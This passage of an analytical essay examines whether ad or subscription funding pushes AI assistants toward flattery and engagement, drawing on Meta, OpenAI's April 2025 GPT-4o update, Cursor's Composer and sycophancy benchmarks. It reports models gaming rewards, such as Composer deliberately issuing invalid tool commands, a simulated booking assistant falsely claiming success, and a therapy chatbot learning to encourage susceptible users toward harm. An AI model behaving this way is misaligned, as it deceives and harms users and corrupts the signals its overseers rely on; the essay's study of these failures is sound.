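The exception was version 12. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually large margin. But the reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and in the live A/B test breadth barely changed while depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model but did not please users, so in this case the A/B test protected users from a bad version. Meta now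 treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

Some of the gains came from improvements that users would welcome. The characters broke their creators' instructions in 5.8% of test replies by version 8, down from 26.6% in version 2. Needless refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Letting people ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. The model also lost some ability, with version 7 scoring 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size.

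The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, but Nie and colleagues don't report how often the characters agreed with users who were wrong. It's therefore impossible to tell how much of the extra engagement came from flattery.

### Choosing which version to release

Choosing between versions of an assistant by A/B test can make it more flattering even if every training example is sound. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

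Suppose a company builds five versions of its assistant that differ slightly by chance. It tests them all and releases the one with the highest return rate. If the differences follow a bell curve, the best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much the versions typically differ.) Now suppose that across versions, flattery and return rate have a correlation of 0.3. The winner will then be more flattering than the average version by

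0.3 × 1.16 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations

although nobody considered flattery when choosing it.

Suppose the share of arguments that support what the user already thinks varies across the versions with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Each release would then raise that share by about 0.7 points. If every round starts from the version chosen in the previous one and produces as much variation, ten releases would raise it by 7 points, nearly half the 15-point gap between the ordinary chatbot and the more flattering one in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

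Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result for choosing the best of several answers, and the arithmetic is the same for choosing the best of several models. If there are *N* candidates,

change in flattery = N × Cov(flattery, U^(N−1))

where *U* is a candidate's rank on the measure being used, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together. As *N* grows, the formula gives more and more weight to candidates near the top. With five candidates and the assumptions above, it gives the same 0.35.

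Errors in the test weaken the effect. If half of the variation in the measured return rates is due to chance, flattery rises by about 0.25 standard deviations per release instead of 0.35.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that the correlation between flattery and return rate could be zero or slightly negative for mostly economic decisions, while Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that it is positive for personal matters. The same A/B test could therefore push a companion app toward flattery and a tax assistant away from it. A general-purpose assistant has both kinds of users, and its overall return rate doesn't show this difference.

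A company that measures flattery can correct for it. Suppose it subtracts 0.3 points from a version's score for every standard deviation of flattery, with return rates also measured in standard deviations. On average, the winning version is then no more flattering than the others, and the gain in return rate falls only from 1.16 to 1.11 standard deviations. If the correlation between flattery and return rate were 0.8, and the penalty were raised to match, the company would have to give up 40% of the gain. So if flattery does little to bring people back, a company that ends up with a flattering assistant has probably just failed to check. The stronger the effect, the more return visits the company has to give up to avoid flattery, and the value of those visits depends on how it earns its money.

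### Users who are easier to manipulate

An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the models on the ratings and started another round.

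In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In another, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use or theft. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details about their lives and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible, but the chatbot learned to target them even without that clue.

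In Williams and colleagues' simulation, training led the model to behave differently with different people, though no one had decided that it should. A company could also do this deliberately, by flattering only the customers who like flattery.

The researchers' safeguards worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Public tests for sycophancy often failed to detect any change.

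Williams and colleagues designed their experiment so that harming certain users earned high ratings. Their results therefore show that training on ratings can lead a model to harm users, but not how often this happens. They also made ratings the main objective, whereas Meta combined hearts with scores for helpfulness and safety. They reply that only a small minority of real users would have to rate harmful answers highly for the problem to arise.

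Later work on real users has found milder failures, such as Meta's needless goodbyes. But neither Meta paper reports whether lonely or suggestible people received different replies from other users. Role-play, relationship support and companionship would be natural places to look for such differences, since Han and colleagues found the largest increases in hearts there.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small number of malicious ratings from ordinary users can make a model spread false information to all of its users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends earlier tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics change people's beliefs and decisions about public policy, finance and health. Running such tests on a model before and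 after it learned from users' ratings would be a good way to check whether Williams and colleagues' findings hold for real people.

### The same methods without advertisers

Neither of Meta's methods depends on advertising. The models learned from hearts, thumbs-up and further messages, and a company that sells only subscriptions can collect all of these. It could even have more reason to use them if it believed they predicted renewals.

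Cursor, a coding tool sold to programmers by subscription, already trains its model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns billions of tokens of real use into rewards for the model. The company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.3% more of the model's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

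Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally ignored attempts in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, such as the one that reads files. The model learned to give invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

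Jackson and colleagues argue that users with real work to do are harder to fool than a simulated test. That is plausible for programmers, who find out fairly soon whether code runs, but less so for people asking whether to leave a job.

Learning from user reactions can make a product less intrusive. Cursor's system for suggesting code as people type learned to offer a suggestion only when the programmer was likely to accept it. According to ZenML, a software company that collects engineering case studies, the system then made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

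Meta's and Cursor's results differ largely because Meta used heart reactions, which reflect how an answer felt, while Cursor used edits that users kept, which indicate whether the answer was useful. Subscriptions might encourage a company to prefer signals of usefulness, but most conversations produce nothing comparable to a kept edit. Investors also have priorities other than usefulness. In *RL in Real Life*, the venture capital firm Greylock recommends training on user signals to raise retention and "product stickiness."

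### Whose conversations the companies use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat their free and paying consumers much the same when it comes to training. They treat business customers differently.

| Company | Personal accounts, free or paid | After a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on chats unless the user opts out | May train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out | No training by default |
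| Anthropic | May train on chats if the user allows it | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | No training by default, but may use rated chats |
| Google | May train on chats if the "Keep activity" setting is on | May use the rating and the last 24 hours of chats, even if the setting is off | No training without permission |

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* sets out the rules for personal accounts, and its article *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. A Pro subscriber paying $200 a month therefore has to opt out, just as a free user does.

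Since revising its privacy policy in autumn 2025, Anthropic has asked consumers for permission to train on their chats. The same terms apply to Free, Pro and Max accounts, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic removes the user's identity from ratings before using them. At its business customers, an employee can make a chat available for training by clicking thumbs-up.

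Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* makes no exception for subscribers to its consumer plans. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats*, written by a Gemini Pro subscriber, describes the app's warning that people might read saved conversations to improve Google's AI. Turning off the setting that allows this also disables some of Gemini's connections to other apps. The table's information about Google's business customers comes from Proton, a competitor that sells privacy software. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if that changes.

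Paying for a consumer plan doesn't keep a person's reactions out of training. Using a plan bought by an employer usually does, but that is because businesses demand confidentiality, not because of concerns about engagement.

The special treatment of ratings can also skew what the companies learn. If someone has opted out, OpenAI can train only on the conversations they chose to rate. Meta's experience suggests that these will include many pleasant endings and emotional exchanges, and relatively few dull but useful answers, such as help with spreadsheets.

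These policies establish what data the companies may use, but not how they use it. A thumbs-up could become part of a reward, help to choose training examples or alert an engineer to a problem. In its 2025 post-mortem on GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged using ratings as a reward. Google describes one process that should favor accuracy. Its reviewers check whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses.

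Opting out of training doesn't necessarily keep a person out of A/B tests. A company can count an opted-out subscriber's visits without reading their conversations, and Google stores information about how often a person uses Gemini until that person deletes their account. A subscriber who has opted out could still help a more flattering version of an assistant win a test by coming back to it more often.

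## How ChatGPT was tuned before it carried ads

Before ChatGPT carried ads, OpenAI trained it on users' reactions, chose between versions based on how people responded, and set a target for daily use. The evidence comes from OpenAI's account of one failed update and from newspaper interviews with employees, some anonymous.

### How return visits became a measure of success

OpenAI used to judge its work by how impressive its demonstrations were. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. They report that Turley said hiring the company was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether anyone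 used the chatbot. They also found that by April 2025, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure.

OpenAI made the link to revenue explicit that August, writing that people ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and "subscribe for the long haul." If usefulness, return visits and subscriptions all rise together, pursuing whichever is easiest to measure does little harm.

Microsoft had already found that what pleases users doesn't always help them. Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run the company's advertising and web services, wrote on X in April 2025 that when his team gave its chatbot a memory, they planned to let users see and edit the profiles it built of them. But people took offense at descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies," so the team hid the profiles and trained the model to be extremely flattering. Parakhin fought with his team about this until they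 showed him his own profile, which upset him too. He added that the model kept flattering people even with its memory switched off, and that a second, blunter model would cost too much.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* uses Parakhin's remarks to explain the origin of ChatGPT's flattery. But Willison (2025) says the remarks were about Bing, which fits VentureBeat's (2025) description of Parakhin's job at Microsoft. Bing makes its money from advertising, so his account is weak evidence about subscriptions. It does suggest that any company might make its assistant flatter users to avoid offending them.

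### Learning from millions of choices

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's standard model in May 2024. Much of what is publicly known about its training comes from a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, OpenAI showed ChatGPT users two answers side by side and asked which they preferred. It used their choices to train GPT-4o. Employees called this method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization."

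Early versions trained heavily in this way did little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, it did far better than expected. OpenAI also tracked how much GPT-4o added to ChatGPT's daily users and announced the results to employees. A person who worked on the model told the Journal that the increase was "like a 'wow' bump."

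Some employees warned that relying too heavily on users' choices could make the model unsafe. Schechner and colleagues quote one who described the method as training a separate model to match users' preferences, then maximizing the score that model gives.

The growth in daily users may have come from GPT-4o's flattery, its ability to work with speech and images, or both, and the report doesn't separate the two. The LM Arena result is better evidence that a model's manner mattered, because voters strongly preferred a model that OpenAI had found hardly more capable in its own tests.

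### The April 2025 update

For the update it released in April 2025, OpenAI built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. It then A/B tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

A team called Model Behavior also tried HH by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check." The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on April 24 and finishing the next day.

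Users quickly posted examples of ChatGPT's flattery. It told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. VentureBeat quotes a reply in which it congratulated someone for taking control after they claimed, in a test message, to have stopped taking medication and left their family, who they said were sending radio signals through the walls.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

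OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explained that the company trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

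For example, suppose the main reward is 0.3 points higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, while users' ratings are 0.5 points higher for the flattering answer. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.14 points (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.02. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the ratings' share would therefore be harmless separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win.

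OpenAI's account and the Times' differ on some important points.

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
| Internal testers | Some felt it was slightly off, but hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy | The Model Behavior team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy |
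| Cause | Several changes combined, with user ratings probably making the problem worse | Too much weight on conversations that users liked |
| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | One from March that Altman also considered too flattering |

The daily return result matters most for the debate about subscriptions. OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns" but didn't give HH's results. If the four employees are right, a noticeably more flattering assistant brought real users back more often, which the experiments with paid participants couldn't establish. But HH also included memory changes and more recent data, so flattery may not have caused the increase. Choosing the best of several versions also tends to favor one whose test results were high partly by chance.

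OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI did not require new versions to pass one before release. This fits Turley's description of the flattery as a bug, since nobody appears to have asked for it. But OpenAI's own experts had warned it, and it gave more weight to users' reactions. It has since promised to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

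Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for three days in November 2023, called flattery "the inevitable result" of using A/B tests to shape a model's personality, and said the same thing was happening with Microsoft's Copilot. "Inevitable" is too strong, because a company can test for flattery and reject versions that show it, though OpenAI hadn't done so.

Restoring the March version, known internally as GG, solved only part of the problem. OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's improvements in math, science and coding, so GG stayed the default model. ChatGPT still grew from 500 million weekly users at the end of March to about 700 million in early August, according to Turley, whom Willison quotes. ChatGPT didn't need HH to keep growing, but these figures don't show how fast it would have grown with a less flattering model than GG.

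### The old model returns for people who pay

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable." Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found the new model safer and better at detecting mental health problems. But many users found it cold and protested. Within days Altman said GPT-4o would remain available to paying users, and OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

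In its January announcement of GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that some Plus and Pro subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. But Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT*, quotes Turley as saying that some users felt just as strongly that GPT-5 was better.

In October, Altman said GPT-4o was harming some users but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. Free users couldn't choose it. This is the clearest example in the case of paying customers getting a more agreeable assistant because they asked for it. However, choosing between models was a general feature of paid plans, so OpenAI may not have meant to charge for GPT-4o's warmth in particular.

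### A growth target and a memo

That spring, OpenAI had declared a "code orange," an internal alarm, over sycophancy. In October it declared another over growth. Turley told employees that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever before and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

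A company can reach such a target by attracting new users or by getting existing ones to come back more often. If ChatGPT had gained no new users, someone who opened it three days a week would have had to open it about 3.15 days a week to meet the target. That is a modest increase, and Meta's best update to its AI characters raised a similar measure by 8.8%. But the target counted daily visits whether or not they helped anyone.

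OpenAI also continued to work on safety. It said in the same month that changes to GPT-5 had made the model's answers about mental health 65% less likely to fall short of the company's guidelines. It let users choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly." The company described its aim as "healthy engagement."

In December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red." Schechner and colleagues report that he told employees to put other projects aside for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." For example, he said, "we should be at the top of things like LM arena." He also wanted ChatGPT to adapt more to individual users.

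A thumbs-down can reveal a wrong answer, so better use of user signals doesn't have to mean more flattery. According to the Journal, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback. A spokeswoman said the company balanced that feedback with expert review and safety testing. But Altman was recommending the type of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and setting a target on a site where people vote for the answer they prefer.

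In the memo, Altman also delayed the introduction of ads, Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. OpenAI was already testing them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*, but users didn't see any until February. So in the short term, Altman prioritized making ChatGPT more popular over selling ads.

ChatGPT's popularity mattered for subscriptions too. OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company needed more subscription revenue to satisfy investors while it tried to raise another $100 billion.

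### GPT-4o's retirement and the lawsuits

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, four days after it began testing ads. Some business and education customers could use the model in customized chatbots until April 3. In its announcement, OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it had made newer models warmer and more customizable. According to To Vima, OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that called for Altman to be retired instead of GPT-4o.

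OpenAI retired GPT-4o but tried to keep some of its appeal. That didn't necessarily mean keeping its sycophancy, because a model can be warm without being sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Its notes on a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, again described changes to tone and conversational flow as a response to users.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In early 2026 a California judge combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and a killing. Some plaintiffs argue that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI calls the situations heartbreaking and says it continues to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. The company and some others also argue that the extent to which chatbots cause such crises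 is still unclear.

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in order to win users' trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average can still include a small number of very heavy users, and it doesn't measure whether users return daily, which is the measure on which HH did well.

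### Whether subscriptions were responsible

An AI company can face pressure to increase engagement even without advertisers. When OpenAI earned nothing from ads and got most of its revenue from consumer subscriptions, it tracked daily use, trained ChatGPT on what users preferred, and released a flattering version that had tested well.

It is harder to show that subscriptions caused the pressure. Most ChatGPT users paid nothing, so OpenAI's user counts mostly reflected free users' behavior. A company interested only in renewals would have looked at its subscribers separately. Free users were potential subscribers, but they also helped OpenAI compete with Google and impress investors. Altman had been describing ads as a last resort since 2024, so OpenAI may have sought a large audience partly to sell advertising later.

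People who think subscriptions reduce the pressure to maximize engagement can point out that OpenAI withdrew HH even though it had apparently made users more likely to return each day. OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o with a less agreeable model and eventually retired the older one, against the wishes of some users who were paying for it. But an advertising company might have done the same after so much bad publicity, so it's unclear from these decisions how much of OpenAI's restraint came from its business model.

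Retiring GPT-4o probably cost OpenAI little. Only paying users could choose the model, and about 6.6% of ChatGPT's users paid, so 0.1% of all users is roughly 1.5% of subscribers. OpenAI would have lost about that share if they had all cancelled, or somewhat more if people who used the model less often had also left. Giving up HH could have cost more, but OpenAI hasn't published how much HH raised daily return or whether it affected renewals.

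More evidence may come from a separate investigation led by New York and California. New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI's documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. If those documents include separate HH test results for free users and subscribers, they could show whether flattery made subscribers more likely to return.

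## Whether assistants funded in different ways behave differently

If advertising makes assistants worse, Claude should flatter people less and do less to keep them talking than assistants from companies that sell ads. It did in some older tests, but assistants from OpenAI and xAI scored better in two of the most recent ones. Too few companies make assistants, and the companies differ in too many other ways, for the scores to isolate the effect of funding.

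### How few companies there are to compare

Of the companies that make the best-known assistants, only Anthropic has no advertising business, but some of the others are hard to classify. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Meta's official documents didn't disclose any paid placement inside Meta AI's answers as of May 2026. Ji and colleagues note that the assistant combines a free service with paid bundles for heavier use.

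Gemini had no sponsored buttons in March 2026, according to Search Engine Land, but Google earns most of its money from ads elsewhere. xAI sells subscriptions to Grok, which is also built into X, a social network that sells ads.

If a researcher ranks assistants from five companies, only one of which has no ads, that company has a one-in-five chance of coming first even if funding makes no difference. Researchers usually want the chance of such a lucky result to be below one in 20. Testing the same five companies more thoroughly would measure their behavior more precisely, but the comparison would still include only one company without ads.

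Older tests are even less useful for this purpose, because ChatGPT had no ads until February 2026 either.

### Tests of whether assistants try to keep people

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts they had written to provoke six kinds of undesirable behavior. They chose the six mainly by considering the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, so they evidently didn't expect subscriptions to prevent manipulation.

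One of the six, user retention, appeared in 77% of conversations on average. Averaging the published scores by company gives 64% for Anthropic's four models, 80% for OpenAI's four and 84% for Google's three. Meta's Llama 3 70B had the highest score, at 97%. Critics of advertising would predict roughly this order, but Anthropic's models ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 84% for Claude 3 Opus, which was no better than GPT-4o.

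The category's name is also misleading, because the test measures whether a chatbot tries to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is, and not whether users come back. A chatbot that claims to be lonely would fail, while one that ends every complete answer by offering a checklist could pass, even though the offer may do more to prolong the conversation.

HumaneBench, a benchmark from late 2025, includes respect for users' attention among its eight principles, according to Built In. It covers 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals. GPT-5 scored highest overall under normal conditions and Meta's Llama models lowest, but nearly every model encouraged unhealthy engagement, according to BambooHR. The testers also told the models to ignore users' well-being. ForkLog reports that 10 of 15 then became harmful, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and two Claude models held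 up. All four came from companies that had no ads at the time. However, OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 deteriorated badly, so the absence of ads was not enough to keep a model from becoming harmful.

The most useful recent test is by Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*. They took messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT, rewrote some to make problems more likely, and sent 969 of them to 26 models. Another model then checked each reply against rules that psychologists helped draw up. The rules prohibit flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, several ways of seeming human, and "engagement hooks," which prolong a conversation or encourage a return visit beyond what the user wanted.

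*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested for 349 kinds of harmful behavior and 460 helpful ones in conversations of up to six turns, with a model playing the user. The table shows results for the latest models in each test. The Gemini figure in the third column combines the rates for original and rewritten messages.

| Company | Where it sells ads | Rules broken in EUDAIMONIA (lower is better) | Harms avoided in ImpactBench (higher is better) |
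|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nowhere | Claude Opus 5.5: 28.6% | Claude Sonnet 5: 63.6%; Claude Opus 5: 59.8% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free and Go | GPT-6 Astra: 19.2% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 68.4%; GPT-5.6 Luna: 66.3% |
| xAI | X | Grok 4.7: 13.8% | Grok 4.6: 64.3% |
| Google | Search and other products | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 33.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 49.9% |

The company without ads ranks third of four in both tests. This is evidence against the idea that refusing ads is enough to produce the best-behaved assistant, but the overall scores also cover behavior that has little to do with keeping subscribers. For example, a model can break one of Huang and colleagues' rules by writing "we humans." On the rules most relevant to engagement, Grok 4.7 was the best of all 26 models at avoiding flattery and engagement hooks, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at not deferring to users.

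ImpactBench's results on emotional dependence are also more favorable to Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided behaviors that encourage dependence in 43 of 72 conversations (60%), compared with an average of 35% for all ten models. But the models avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7% of conversations, so this habit is common to models from companies with very different sources of income.

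MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* warns that these are stress tests and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use. The simulated users often pressed hard for a bad response. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that judged the conversations, was one of the ten tested, and Luna and the related model Terra took the top two places. Outside experts agreed with Luna's verdicts in 83% of the cases they reviewed, but that doesn't rule out a small bias toward models in its own family. Huang and colleagues used a Claude model as their judge and found that judges from OpenAI and Google produced nearly the same ranking.

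Engagement hooks are also hard to define. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 asked people fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. The paper treats this as a possible problem because such questions can help someone in distress think things through. Training an assistant to stop asking questions might improve its score on a test of engagement hooks but make it worse at helping vulnerable people.

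### Scores on sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes several tests for sycophancy. SycEval counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. A test by Perez and colleagues counts how often a model repeats the user's opinions. A third, ELEPHANT, checks whether a model protects the user's self-image too much. A model could do well on one test and badly on another, for example if it stands by correct answers but overpraises users' writing.

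*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), which tested 17 models, reports sycophancy rates of 12% for OpenAI's GPT models, 11% for Google's Gemini models, 35% for Qwen and 40% for Mistral. Google also makes Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. Gemma's rate was 30%, nearly three times Gemini's, even though both come from the same advertising company.

How sycophantic Claude looks depends on which models it is compared with. *SWAY* (2026) scored models on personal disputes from Reddit, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. When users stated their view plainly and with moderate confidence, the three Claude models scored about 0.2, compared with 0.42 for Gemma, 0.64 for Llama and 0.68 for Mistral. Gemma, Llama and Mistral are all open models, so these scores don't show how Claude compares with ChatGPT or Gemini. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested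 questions about images, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 were the least sycophantic of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini were in the middle, and Mistral Small 4 was the most sycophantic.

Small changes in wording can alter these scores a lot. In *SWAY*, Claude Opus's score rose to 0.51, slightly above Gemma's, when users phrased their view as a forceful command. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which models changed their answers 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?" It also warns that researchers often use automated judges without checking whether people agree with them about what is sycophantic. When Huang and colleagues paraphrased some of their prompts, the verdict changed in 22% of comparisons overall and 39% of those about engagement hooks. The changes went both ways about equally, so they should partly cancel out in a model's overall score.

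Claude did best in a test of what might happen if an advertiser were involved. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington gently instructed 23 models to favor a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Goodie, a marketing site, reports how often some of them recommended it:

- Grok 4.1 Fast: 83%
- GPT-5.1: about 50%
- Gemini 3 Pro: 37%
- Claude 4.5 Opus: 28%

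*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the study with 12 models, most of them open, and got similar results. It also found that users could defeat the sponsor's influence with a short request for a table. These tests measure whether a model will put a company's instruction ahead of the user's interests, which matters only if the company gives such an instruction. OpenAI says it gives none. Funding also doesn't easily explain Gemini's score, which was the second best of these four.

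### What else could explain the differences

Newer and more capable models tend to behave better. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, models that ranked higher on LM Arena were less sycophantic. Huang and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models broke 65% of their rules at four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 55% at 32 billion. Differences between Google's small Gemini Flash and Anthropic's large Claude Opus may therefore be partly due to size.

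Training can also change a model's behavior quickly while its maker's source of income stays the same. Grok 3 broke 67.3% of Huang and colleagues' rules, the most of any model. Grok 4.7 broke the fewest 19 months later, and xAI sold subscriptions throughout. That improvement of more than 53 percentage points is far larger than any gap between companies in the table. Grok 4.7 also did best on longer conversations that the researchers had kept private, so training on the published test doesn't fully explain the improvement.

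Kran and colleagues suggest that a company's values may explain why its models resemble one another. If the same values lead Anthropic both to refuse ads and to train Claude to be candid, Claude's candor would be correlated with Anthropic's business model but not caused by it. Anthropic may also train Claude more for the businesses that supply most of its revenue than for people who want companionship.

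### Whether paying gets you a different assistant

ChatGPT Plus subscribers see no ads, but they may still use the same model as free users. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes the model as an update to ChatGPT's "most-used model." Since more than nine in ten users don't pay, free users almost certainly use it too. Subscribers get higher limits and a choice of stronger models, but OpenAI hasn't said that it trains a less flattering version for them.

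If everyone gets the same trained model, free users' preferences can affect the answers subscribers get. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion users, of whom about 100 million pay, so 92% of ratings would come from free users if everyone rated answers equally often. Subscribers probably use ChatGPT more, so their share of ratings is likely to be larger than 8%. Still, someone who buys Plus to escape the effects of advertising gets a model trained partly on feedback from people on other plans.

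Apart from any effect of ads, the tiers may behave differently because free users who reach their limit can end up with a smaller model, and smaller models tend to do worse. Huang and colleagues' results imply that GPT-4o mini broke 43.8% of rules and GPT-4o broke 39.9%. A free user might therefore get a slightly more flattering assistant because OpenAI is saving on computing.

Researchers could separate these effects by sending the same prompts to Free, Go and Plus accounts, once with each plan's usual model and once with the same model on all three. No published test seems to do this. Researchers can't use the API instead, because it leaves out the instructions, memory and other features that ChatGPT adds.

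### ChatGPT before and after ads

OpenAI's introduction of ads offers a better way to study how funding affects an assistant's behavior than comparing different companies does. According to eWeek's *The Ads Are Here*, the company said that answers would still be "optimized based on what's most helpful to you." NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users can't check this without access to OpenAI's training data or methods. Outsiders could still check whether the answers changed, but they would need a record of ChatGPT's answers from before February 2026.

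*ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found that the brands ChatGPT mentioned and the websites it cited began to shift on December 1, 2025. It did not track flattery. The agency connects the shift with the ads announced on January 16, 2026, but the improvements that Altman ordered in his December "code red" could also have changed which brands appeared.

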